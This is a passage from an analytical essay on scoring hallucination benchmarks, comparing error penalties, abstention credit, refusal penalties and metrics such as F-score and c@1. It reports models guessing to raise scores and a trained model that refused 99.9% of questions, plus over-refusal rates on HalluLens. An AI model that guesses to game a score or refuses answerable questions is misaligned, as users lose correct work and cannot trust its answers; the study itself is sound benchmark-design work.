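| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers with a closed rubric. The check reduced it from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 19 wrong ones, which raises its score if the penalty is above 10/19, or about half a point. For the other three models the break-even penalty is lower. An error penalty of 1 would therefore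 have favoured the check even without an open rubric.

With open rubrics, the consistency check improved every model's score at all three penalties above zero. Scores also rose by one or two points at L = 0, but the method was different. The instructions told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. Those gains came from having a second answer to choose from, and abstaining still can't raise accuracy. The experiment does show that a team can adopt a method for spotting doubtful answers without losing accuracy, provided that the system is given the scoring rule and handles doubtful answers accordingly.

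The check also needs two answers and a comparison for each question, while the baseline is the average score of single answers. Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for this extra computation, and they caution that they did not run a controlled comparison between models.

Telling the models the rule helped even without the check. At L = 1 it raised the score by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for GPT-5, 20 for Grok 4 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.5. At L = 0 the biggest change was in Claude Opus 4.5, which went from 37% right to 46%. With the closed rubric it had abstained on about a third of the questions, so its 37% accuracy partly reflected its tendency not to guess.

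A smaller comparison by Kalai and colleagues gives some idea of how much a model loses by not guessing. With a closed rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. (OpenAI's page gives different figures, from another run.) When the prompt stated that only right answers earned credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right. If its other answers stayed about the same, only 9% of the new ones were right. Abstaining on those questions would have scored better, on average, under any penalty above about a tenth of a point for a wrong answer.

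The models were worse at following high thresholds. In Kalai and colleagues' results, abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one, yet all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9 without the check. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9, although the prompt had told them to answer only if their confidence was above those levels. These shares include easy questions, so the answers the models had reason to doubt must have been right much less often.

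### Choosing L when harms differ

To choose L for a particular use, a designer can estimate the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one, both compared with no answer. L is the harm divided by the benefit. If a right answer from a technical help service saves the user ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty, L is 3.

The penalty is hard to set because the same test may cover very different harms. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the maximum load of a lift. For the lift, an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. They also note that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences. Any positive L is compatible with that ranking.

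The choice of penalty can decide which model wins. With a closed rubric and without the check, GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points at L = 0 and lost to it by 2 points at L = 1, so the order changes at a penalty a little below 1. In general, if one model has more right answers and more wrong ones, it leads as long as L is below the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong answers. A benchmark designer can calculate this break-even penalty for any pair of models, and readers can then judge whether the harms they care about warrant a higher or lower one.

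A designer with no particular use in mind can score models at several penalties. With a closed rubric this takes little extra work, because the designer can apply any penalty to the same responses afterwards. An open rubric needs a new set of responses for each penalty, since the model may answer differently. Kalai and colleagues spent about $2,800 on their experiment, which a large laboratory can afford, but a longer test would cost more.

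High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, quotes an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. If a test marks the true answer as wrong on 6.5% of its questions, a model that always gives the true answer loses 1 + L points on each of those questions.

| Error penalty L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
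| Score of a model that is always right | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

If the answer key were wrong on more than 10% of the questions, this model would score below zero at L = 9. Mistakes by the grader have the same effect. A designer who wants a threshold of 90% therefore needs a key and a grader that are both well over 90% reliable. Otherwise a penalty of 1 or 3 is safer, even if the harm from a wrong answer would justify a larger one.

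### What an open rubric doesn't measure

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to how people use these models. This is a serious limitation of open rubrics, which test whether a model can adapt to a stated threshold but not what it does when nobody mentions one. A model could do well at all four penalties and still guess freely in ordinary conversation.

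Everyday language can convey a threshold loosely, but models may still not follow it. In an example from OpenAI, an open-source model was asked to give Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday only "if you know". It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The objection can be partly answered. Even if users never mention a threshold, a company that builds a service on a model can put one in the system prompt, and an open-rubric test is a fair guide to how the model will follow it. A closed rubric with an error penalty suited to the intended use can test default behaviour. Kalai and colleagues think it could also test whether a model can infer how serious a mistake would be, though someone would have to assess the harms first. A benchmark that uses both kinds of rubric can therefore distinguish a model that estimates its chance of error poorly from one that estimates it well but guesses unless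 instructed not to.

According to Ravikumar, scores on public benchmarks affect which models developers release, while the harm from a wrong medical or legal answer occurs where people use the model. A better benchmark penalty influences release decisions, but a hospital would still have to choose its own threshold.

### Training models to follow a threshold

A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is at least t, abstains otherwise, and adjusts when t changes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two conditions to test for this. The share of right answers should be above t for the questions the model answers, and the share it would have got right should be below t for those on which it abstains.

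The second condition detects excessive caution, which the first one misses. Under the closed rubric, about 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were right, and about 9% of those it withheld would have been right. It therefore met both conditions for any threshold between about 9% and 43%. At L = 1, where the threshold is 50%, it answered too often.

Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems whose prompts each stated a random threshold t between 0 and 1. The model received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. But it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where it should always have answered.

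They attribute the failure to noise in the training signal. The size of the penalties may have contributed, since a mistake loses the model 1 point at t = 0.5 and 99 points at t = 0.99. A few draws of t near 1 could have outweighed many ordinary ones.

Their second method has the model state its confidence c with every answer, and applies the threshold afterwards. They rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the threshold unchanged but keeps every score between −1 and 1. They then averaged the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

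- 2c − c² if the answer is right
- −c² if the answer is wrong

A model that is right with probability p and states confidence c scores 2pc − c² points on average, which is highest when c = p. If p is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36, while stating 90% scores 0.27 and stating 100% scores 0.20. Statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper, meaning that only stating the probability honestly gets the highest expected score.

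The rule also rewards correct answers, unlike a pure measure of calibration. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. That model would score zero under the rule that Wu and colleagues derive.

They trained the model only on maths problems, then tested it on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They report how often a model makes the right decision at a threshold of 50%, either by giving a right answer or by withholding a wrong one. The net score is this figure minus the share of questions the model would get wrong if it always answered.

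| | BeyondAIME: accuracy if always answering | BeyondAIME: net score | SimpleQA: accuracy if always answering | SimpleQA: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training | 29.1% | −0.37 | 6.2% | −0.80 |
| The same model after training | 39.5% | 0.18 | 5.8% | −0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.40 | 43.8% | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the trained model was better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on BeyondAIME. The trained model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, against 71% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still had the higher net score because it solved many more problems.

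Training without factual questions still halved the small model's deficit on SimpleQA, which is good evidence that the skill carries over to some extent. But the resulting net score of −0.40 is far worse than abstaining on everything, so "transferable" does not mean that the model had become reliable about facts.

Benchmark designers can use the method without training anything. If they collect a confidence figure with every answer, they can run each model once, apply any threshold afterwards, and compare models at equal coverage. However, a model's stated confidence may not match its behaviour. It might give an answer with 30% confidence when the prompt requests a figure, but give the same answer without any warning when the prompt doesn't.

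### Scoring the whole spread of belief

All of these rules score a single response. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that this misses how a model divides its belief among the alternatives. For example, two models might both give the right answer a probability of 40% on a multiple-choice question that includes "I don't know" as an option. The first gives the wrong answers 59% in total and "I don't know" 1%, while the second gives them 21% and 39%. If each model outputs its most likely option, both are right and get the same mark.

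The Distributional Correctness Score separates them. In its default form, it is

(probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. A model scores 1 if it puts all its probability on the right answer, −1 if it puts it all on wrong answers, and 0 if it puts it all on "I don't know". The formula can also give right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of L. The usual threshold of L / (1 + L) then applies to a model that must choose between one answer and "I don't know".

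Burns applied variants of the score to twelve existing benchmarks and six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model reached only 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its accuracy was 0.678.

The simpler error penalty would also distinguish the two models if we sampled many answers from each according to its probabilities. The average net score would be the probability of the right answer minus the total probability of the wrong ones, which is −0.19 for the first model and 0.19 for the second. The Distributional Correctness Score multiplies this figure by the model's coverage, the share of samples that contain an answer. Repeated sampling also works on questions without fixed options and doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers may not have.

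The score also rewards exaggerated confidence, which is a weakness if the aim is to reward honest uncertainty. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has good reason to think the first is 60% likely. If it assigns them 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 when the first is right and −0.2 when the second is, for an average of 0.04. If it puts 100% on the first, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, five times as much. Burns states that the score is meant to encourage trustworthy behaviour, not calibrated probabilities, but a developer who trained a model to maximise it could end up with one that either answers with complete certainty or doesn't answer at all. The rule used by Wu and colleagues is a better choice for a benchmark that needs honest probabilities.

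## Checking that refusing everything scores badly

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but abstaining may still score too well. A designer can check for this before running any model by computing the always-refuse baseline, the score of a model that abstains on every question. The calculation needs only the scoring formula and u, the share of unanswerable questions. It sets the numbers of right and wrong answers to zero and counts every question as an abstention.

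| Score | Always-refuse baseline | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention recall (share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains) | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention F1 | 2u / (1 + u) | 1 |
| Net score | 0 | 1 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0 | 1 |
| c@1 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third scores clearly fail, since silence gets the best possible result. The others need a closer look.

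The calculation is worth repeating for a model that answers one question it is sure of and abstains on the rest. *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (Peñas and Rodrigo, 2011) describes such a model as a cheating system. It gets every question it answers right, but its net score on a 100-question test is only 0.01.

### Silence in fourth place

A baseline of zero is a bad result only if real models score well above zero. On AA-Omniscience, most of them don't.

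Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. A program based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The prompt asks for just the answer, and adds that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

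100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

This is the net score multiplied by 100. Partially correct answers count in the denominator but score zero, the same as abstentions.

Only three of the 36 models in the November 2025 results scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. It would also have had the lowest hallucination rate, 0%, and only its accuracy, also 0%, would have shown that something was wrong.

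They reply that such behaviour is rare in practice. Among the 36 models, the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. But heavy refusal is less rare on other tests. Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of SimpleQA unattempted in Wei and colleagues' results, and three models declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, also found that training can produce a model that refuses almost every question. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a fixed credit. With no credit for abstaining, the trained model answered 49% of the test questions correctly. With a credit of 0.05, it refused 99.9% of them and got none right.

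In theory, a credit of 0.05 should make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than a multi-step search. A model that hasn't yet learned to search well probably scores higher by refusing at first, and then never gets the practice it needs. When they first trained the model on 5,000 worked examples, it refused only 24% of questions, even with a credit of 0.2. A developer who trains a capable model to do well on the Omniscience Index may therefore never see this collapse, but the behaviour of models trained for other goals isn't enough to rule it out.

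Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead of a full point for a wrong answer. The table shows scores under both penalties, calculated from their published accuracy and hallucination rates. The scores are approximate because those rates are rounded.

| | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 21 |
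| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 5 |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller penalty, all four models score higher than they would by refusing every question. But the confidence threshold also falls from 50% to 33%, so a model can raise its expected score by giving some answers that are probably wrong. GPT-5 overtakes Claude 4.5 Haiku, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

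I don't think the fourth place is a fault in the formula. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a user would have been better off without the other 33 models' answers to these questions. Most models would probably score above zero under the same rule on questions that expert users find easier. The designer can lower the penalty if L = 1 overstates the harm, but wanting to rank refusing everything lower isn't a good enough reason.

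### Abstention F1

Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention recall and precision (the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always refuses has a recall of 1 and a precision of u, which gives 2u / (1 + u).

| Share of unanswerable questions (u) | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention F1 for always refusing | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

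On a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that refuses everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its abstention F1 is 0.67, which is hard to beat. A model that abstains on half of the unanswerable questions and answers all the answerable ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Abstention F1 gives it the same score of 0.67, even though the first model answers nothing.

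Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate F1 for AbstentionBench, but concentrate on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained without reason. Like the defence of the Omniscience Index, this justification rests on how the models in the study behaved, and it may not hold once developers train models to abstain.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, uses abstention F1 as its primary measure on the same benchmark. It compares five ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. On QAQA, a set of questions with doubtful assumptions, the five versions scored between 0.56 and 0.58. Always refusing would beat all of them if more than 41% of the questions were unanswerable, since the break-even share is F1 / (2 − F1). Readers therefore need to know the share of unanswerable questions to tell whether a model's abstention F1 is better than it would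 get by always refusing.

Abstention F1 also ignores whether the answers are right. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 got a perfect F1 of 1 on a set of controversial questions, but its accuracy was only 50%. It must have answered the other half wrongly, unless the grader that detected abstentions disagreed with the one that checked answers. Pan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to severe over-abstention, but that can't be the explanation if the F1 is correct, because even one needless abstention would have lowered the model's precision.

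A designer who wants to keep F1 can calculate it separately for answering and refusing, then average the two scores. A model that always refuses has an F1 of zero for answering, so its average falls to 0.33 on a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions. The designer still has to report accuracy on the answerable questions alongside this average.

### F-score and c@1

Two older kinds of score give silence nothing by making the right answers count for more than a simple sum would. The F-score that Wei and colleagues publish for SimpleQA is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of given answers that are right. With R right answers, W wrong ones and A abstentions, it works out as

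F = 2R / (2R + 2W + A)

Zhang and colleagues use the same formula under the name RA-F1, for "reliability-aware".

Peñas and Rodrigo's score, c@1, comes from question-answering competitions. They give abstentions some credit, as if the system would have got a share of its unanswered questions right. They reject most candidates for that share because a system could use them to cheat.

| Credit for each abstention | Result |
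|---|---|
| 0 | The score is accuracy, so guessing pays |
| 1 | Always refusing gets a perfect score |
| 0.5 | The ranking is the same as for the net score |
| Share of given answers that are right | One sure answer and 99 abstentions score 1 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | One wrong answer and 99 abstentions score 0.99 |
| Share of all questions answered correctly | The score is c@1, and always refusing scores 0 |

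With N questions in total, the last choice gives

c@1 = R/N + (R/N) × (A/N)

In other words, c@1 is accuracy multiplied by one plus the abstention rate. For a model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions:

- F-score: 120 / (120 + 20 + 30) = 0.71
- c@1: 0.60 × 1.30 = 0.78
- Net score: (60 − 10) / 100 = 0.50

Both scores also handle the cheating system well. One right answer and 99 abstentions give it about 0.02 on each.

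These scores do reward good abstentions. In a 2009 competition with 500 questions, one system got 237 right and 156 wrong, and left 107 unanswered. Another got 236 right and 264 wrong. Both had an accuracy of 0.47, but the first had a c@1 of 0.58 and the second 0.47. Peñas and Rodrigo also tested how often a difference between two systems was large enough to trust. With 250 questions, it was large enough in 58% of comparisons with c@1, 59% with the net score and 55% with accuracy, so c@1 had no real advantage over the net score in this test.

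### What the F-score costs

The F-score makes guessing attractive at surprisingly low odds. Call the denominator D, so that F = 2R / D. If a model answers a question on which it had abstained, D rises by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The numerator rises by 2 if the answer is right. With a probability p of being right, the F-score after the guess averages

(2R + 2p) / (D + 1)

This is higher than 2R / D whenever p is greater than R / D, which equals F/2. So the model with 60 right answers gains from any guess with more than a 35% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues prove that guessing helps when the chance is above 50%, and credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem. Their proof is correct but understates the problem, because the threshold F/2 is at most 50% and usually much less.

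Models with the lowest F-scores can gain from the least accurate guesses. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2% on SimpleQA, so guesses with a 5% chance of being right would raise it. If the model had guessed with that accuracy on every question it left unattempted, its right answers would have risen from 5% to 9% of all questions, its wrong answers from 20% to 91%, and its F-score from 8.2% to 8.9%.

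Zhang and colleagues' results show the same insensitivity in practice. Of the models that started from worked examples, the one trained with no credit for abstaining got 55% of the questions right and 44% wrong. The one trained with a credit of 0.4 got 47% right and 19% wrong. Their F-scores were 0.556 and 0.561, so someone choosing between them by F-score would hardly notice that the first gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

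For c@1, the threshold is R / (N + A − 1), which is 47% for the model with 60 right answers. It can rise above 50% for a very accurate model, but is again very low for a weak one. Peñas and Rodrigo object to a fixed credit because it rewards all systems equally for abstaining, however well they do on the questions they answer. But a wrong answer does the same harm whichever model gives it. Under c@1, an abstention is worth about 0.6 points to a model with 60% accuracy and only 0.05 points to one with 5% accuracy, even though the weaker model has more reason to abstain.

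Both scores avoid rewarding a model that refuses every question, but they also give zero to a model that gets every question wrong, so they can't distinguish the two. The net score gives 0 to the first and −1 to the second. For a hallucination benchmark, I think this is a stronger reason to prefer the net score than its baseline of zero is to reject it.

### A penalty for needless refusals

Designers who include unanswerable questions often give points for abstaining on them. This makes silence profitable. If each correct abstention earns b points, a model that always refuses scores u × b. One remedy is a refusal penalty, r, which deducts points for abstaining on an answerable question. The always-refuse baseline then becomes

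u × b − (1 − u) × r

A model that refuses every question gets a negative score only if r, the penalty for refusing an answerable question, is greater than u × b / (1 − u), where u is the fraction of questions that are unanswerable and b is the number of points for each correct abstention. If 20% of questions are unanswerable and each correct abstention earns one point, r must be above 0.25.

The penalty has a side effect. Suppose the model can tell that a question is answerable but isn't sure of the answer. Answering is still worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, but abstaining is now worth −r instead of 0. The threshold therefore falls from L / (1 + L) to

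(L − r) / (1 + L)

The table shows how far it falls when b = 1 and r is just large enough to lower the always-refuse baseline's score to zero.

| Share of unanswerable questions | Refusal penalty needed | Threshold at L = 1 | Threshold at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 44% | 72% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 38% | 69% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 0% | 0% |

On an evenly split test with L = 1, the refusal penalty has to be as large as the error penalty. A model that recognises a question as answerable then loses no more by guessing wrong than by refusing, so the refusal penalty brings back the incentive to guess that error penalties were supposed to remove.

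The effect is weaker if the model can't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If 20% of questions are unanswerable, r is 0.25, and a model assigns a question an 80% chance of being answerable, abstaining earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points. This is the same as under the net score, so the refusal penalty adds no incentive to guess. The penalty mainly encourages guessing on questions that clearly have an answer, such as a person's date of birth, and models make up facts most often on those questions.

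A designer can restore a threshold of t by raising the error penalty L to (t + r) / (1 − t), which is 3 when r = 1 and t = 50%. On an answerable question, a right answer then scores 1, an abstention −1 and a wrong answer −3. These are the original scores of 1, 0 and −1 doubled, minus one point each. If the penalty for answering an unanswerable question stays at 1, the two changes together give the same ranking as counting every answerable question twice. The designer may want that double weighting, and it's easier to explain than a pair of penalties.

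### When every abstention costs the same

On a test like SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, all the questions are answerable, so a refusal penalty applies to every abstention alike. It then does nothing that a smaller error penalty wouldn't do. Adding r to each of the three scores and dividing by 1 + r gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L′ for a wrong one, where

L′ = (L − r) / (1 + r)

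The ranking doesn't change, because every model's total goes through the same conversion. For example, an error penalty of 1 with a refusal penalty of one third ranks models in the same order as an error penalty of 0.5 alone, which is the change Jackson and colleagues suggest. A model that always refuses would score −33 instead of 0 on their index, but it would hold the same place in the table.

Always refusing also scores below zero on a test with unanswerable questions if the designer deducts r for every abstention, including the correct ones. A negative score for the always-refuse baseline therefore doesn't prove that a scoring rule discourages abstention. It is safer to compare the baseline with the scores of a few plausible models, such as one that always guesses and one that abstains with reasonable care.

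### A penalty that depends on what the model knows

An ideal refusal penalty would apply only when the model could have answered correctly. Pan and colleagues derive a reward of this kind for training. It equals the expected loss that abstaining avoids minus the expected gain it gives up. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and the chance of being right is p, the reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Abstaining therefore earns 1 point on a question the model always gets wrong, 0 when its chance is 50%, and −1 on a question it always gets right. The threshold for answering stays at 50%, because abstaining is worth more than answering only when p is below that.

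The estimate of p comes from having the model respond to each question eight times and counting how many of its attempted answers are right. If the model abstains all eight times, there is no estimate and the adjustment doesn't apply, so a model that always refuses avoids the penalty.

A benchmark could get round this by asking each question a second time and not allowing the model to abstain. But the rule would still fail the always-refuse test on hard questions. A model that gets 22% of the questions right when it has to answer would average 0.56 points for refusing them all, while one that gets 80% right would average -0.60. Refusing everything would score higher the less a model knows, which makes no sense for a ranking, though it can be useful in training, where the aim is to teach one model its own limits.

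### Reporting needless refusals separately

A benchmark can also avoid the problem by not combining everything into one score. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separately report a "false refusal rate", which is the same as the over-refusal rate. It is the share of 5,000 short questions that a model declines to answer. A language model writes new questions for each test from Wikipedia pages. The researchers assume that these pages were in every model's training data, so a model should answer all of the questions.

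Two other figures for the same questions are the share of given answers that are wrong and the share of all questions answered correctly. A separate set of questions about invented animals, medicines, businesses and other things gives the "false acceptance rate", the share of cases in which the model fails to abstain. A model that always refused would get the best possible false acceptance rate, 0%, but it would also have a false refusal rate of 100% and no correct answers, so the figures together would show that it performs badly.

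The false refusal rate also affects how we interpret the false acceptance rate. The table converts the false acceptance rate to its complement, the share of invented things on which the model abstains.

| | Abstains on invented things | Abstains on answerable questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 6 |
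| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second-best of the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested if judged only on questions about invented things. But it abstains almost as often on ordinary questions, so most of its good result seems to come from a general tendency to refuse. Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern with their invented terms. The difference in the last column is only a rough guide because the two sets of questions also differ in form, with one asking for short facts and the other for descriptions.

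The term "false refusal" is a little harsh, because a page may have been in the training data without the model having learned every fact on it. Bang and colleagues found that models refused more often on questions from obscure pages. When Llama 3.1 405B did answer, it was wrong 27% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4o, which hardly ever refused. Ranking models by their false refusal rate would therefore reward guessing as much as ranking them by accuracy does.

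### Minimum coverage

A designer who needs a single ranking can set a minimum coverage. For example, a model might have to answer at least half of the answerable questions to be ranked. This excludes a model that always refuses and one that answers only a single question it is sure of, without changing how individual questions are scored.

The drawback is that the minimum can make a careful model hallucinate if it falls just short. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 38 of them right, for a net score of 36 points. It has only a 10% chance of getting each of the other questions right. To reach the minimum of 50 answers, it would have to guess ten more times, which would add about one right answer and nine wrong ones. Its net score would fall to about 28, and the share of its answers that are wrong would rise from 5% to about 22%.

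A model can meet a minimum coverage requirement with nonsense answers. Requiring a minimum number of right answers instead would prevent that, but a model just short of that number would then gain from any guess, however unlikely to be right.

The minimum should therefore be low enough that a careful model can meet it without guessing. How low depends on the test. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of HalluLens's short questions but only 23% of its requests for longer answers, which came from less obscure pages. A minimum of 50% would exclude the model from the short-question ranking but not from the longer-answer ranking. On very hard questions, a minimum of 10% or 20% may be enough, since it is meant to catch models that answer almost nothing.

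### Making credit for refusals conditional

A milder rule keeps every model in the ranking but credits correct abstentions only for models that reach the minimum coverage. A model that always refuses then earns nothing for its correct abstentions, and the designer doesn't need a refusal penalty.

We can compare this with the other options on an example test with 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions and an error penalty of 1. On the answerable questions, a fairly careful model gets 30 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 15. It abstains on 35 of the unanswerable questions and makes up answers to the other 15. The last column gives the threshold for a question the model knows is answerable.

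| Rule | Careful model | Always refuses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a correct abstention, no refusal penalty | 45 | 50 | 50% |
| The same, with a refusal penalty of 0.25 | 41 | 38 | 38% |
| The same, with a refusal penalty of 1 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 point for a correct abstention, if coverage of answerable questions is at least 50% | 45 | 0 | 50%, except near the minimum |
| 1 point for a correct abstention, multiplied by coverage of answerable questions | 35 | 0 | 15% |
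| No points for any abstention (net score) | 10 | 0 | 50% |

Under the first rule, a model that refuses every question scores higher than the careful model. A refusal penalty of 0.25 is enough to reverse that order, but the model that refuses everything still gets a high positive score.

The fifth rule avoids the fourth's sudden jump but contains a hidden refusal penalty. Each extra answer raises coverage of the 50 answerable questions by 2 percentage points, which adds 0.7 points to the credit for the 35 correct abstentions. A wrong answer then lowers the total score by only 0.3 points, so guessing raises the model's expected score whenever it has more than a 15% chance of being right.

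Zhang and colleagues use a gradual rule of this kind in training, with more success. They first measure how often the model answers each question correctly, and set a higher credit for abstaining on the questions it usually gets wrong. They then use these figures to calculate what share of responses should be refusals. The credit grows if the model refuses less often than that and shrinks if it refuses more often, falling to −1 if it refuses everything.

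With the preferred setting, the model trained from scratch refused 25% of the test questions instead of 99.9%. The model that started from worked examples got 53% right and 28% wrong, compared with 55% and 44% when abstentions scored zero. The method needs an estimate of how often each model should refuse, so a public benchmark that used it would have to set a different standard for every model.

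For most benchmarks, the last rule in the table is the simplest that works. A correct abstention earns no points, but it scores better than a made-up answer, which loses one point. Refusing everything scores zero whatever the mix of questions, and the rule doesn't need a minimum coverage. Under this rule, the highest possible score on this test is 50, because half of the questions can't earn points, but a designer can divide by the share of answerable questions if a maximum of 100 is easier to read.

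## Building tasks with several separately scored parts

The scoring rules so far assume one question per prompt. People often ask for several things at once, and a single grade for the whole reply can hide how the model handled each part. One sample abstention in the grading prompt from *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) answers a question about Barack Obama's children by saying that he has two, that one is Malia, and that the model isn't sure about the other. If each child were a separate question, this reply would count as one right answer and one abstention.

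A compound task is a single prompt that asks for several things, called parts, which are scored separately. In a hallucination benchmark, most parts can be answerable and one or two unanswerable, so a good reply has to answer some parts and abstain on others.

### Writing the parts and their keys

Suppose a designer writes a two-page description of an invented museum. The prompt includes the text and asks for the museum's opening year, its architect, the size of its collection, the price of a ticket and the name of its director. The text covers everything except the director. A designer can build tasks like this in six steps:

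1. Write five parts that don't depend on one another, and check that the wording of one doesn't give away the answer to another.
2. Make one or two parts unanswerable by removing the sentence that holds the answer, and keep the original version for comparison.
3. Give each part its own key, which is either an accepted answer or "should abstain".
4. Tell the model that it may reply "cannot tell" to any part.
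5. Grade each part against its own key.
6. If the model refuses the whole task, record an abstention on every part, and count these refusals separately as well.

The number of unanswerable parts should vary between tasks. If every task has exactly one, a model can learn to refuse one part per prompt, regardless of which parts it can answer. Out of 100 tasks, 20 could have no unanswerable part, 60 could have one and 20 could have two, which still makes 20% of the parts unanswerable.

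The key also has to specify what information the model may use, which can differ between parts. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) has models copy handwritten Indian prescriptions into a form. Nearly all the fields must come from the page. The exception is each medicine's active ingredient, which the model has to work out because doctors usually write only the brand name. Somil and colleagues therefore count an ingredient as fabricated only if it is wrong.

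Letting a model answer "cannot tell" can keep it from inventing answers, though this works much better for some models than others. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social-media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. In free text, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with required fields and no way to decline, it made one up every time. It never made one up when each field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. The nine open-weight models (those that anyone can download) used this option much less, and still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials.

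Most of these figures come from 40 trials each, and even 40 invented answers out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 91%. Usman also made all the scored fields unanswerable at once, so the experiment doesn't show how one unanswerable part affects the others. But it does show that a form without a way to abstain can measure obedience to the form instead of honesty.

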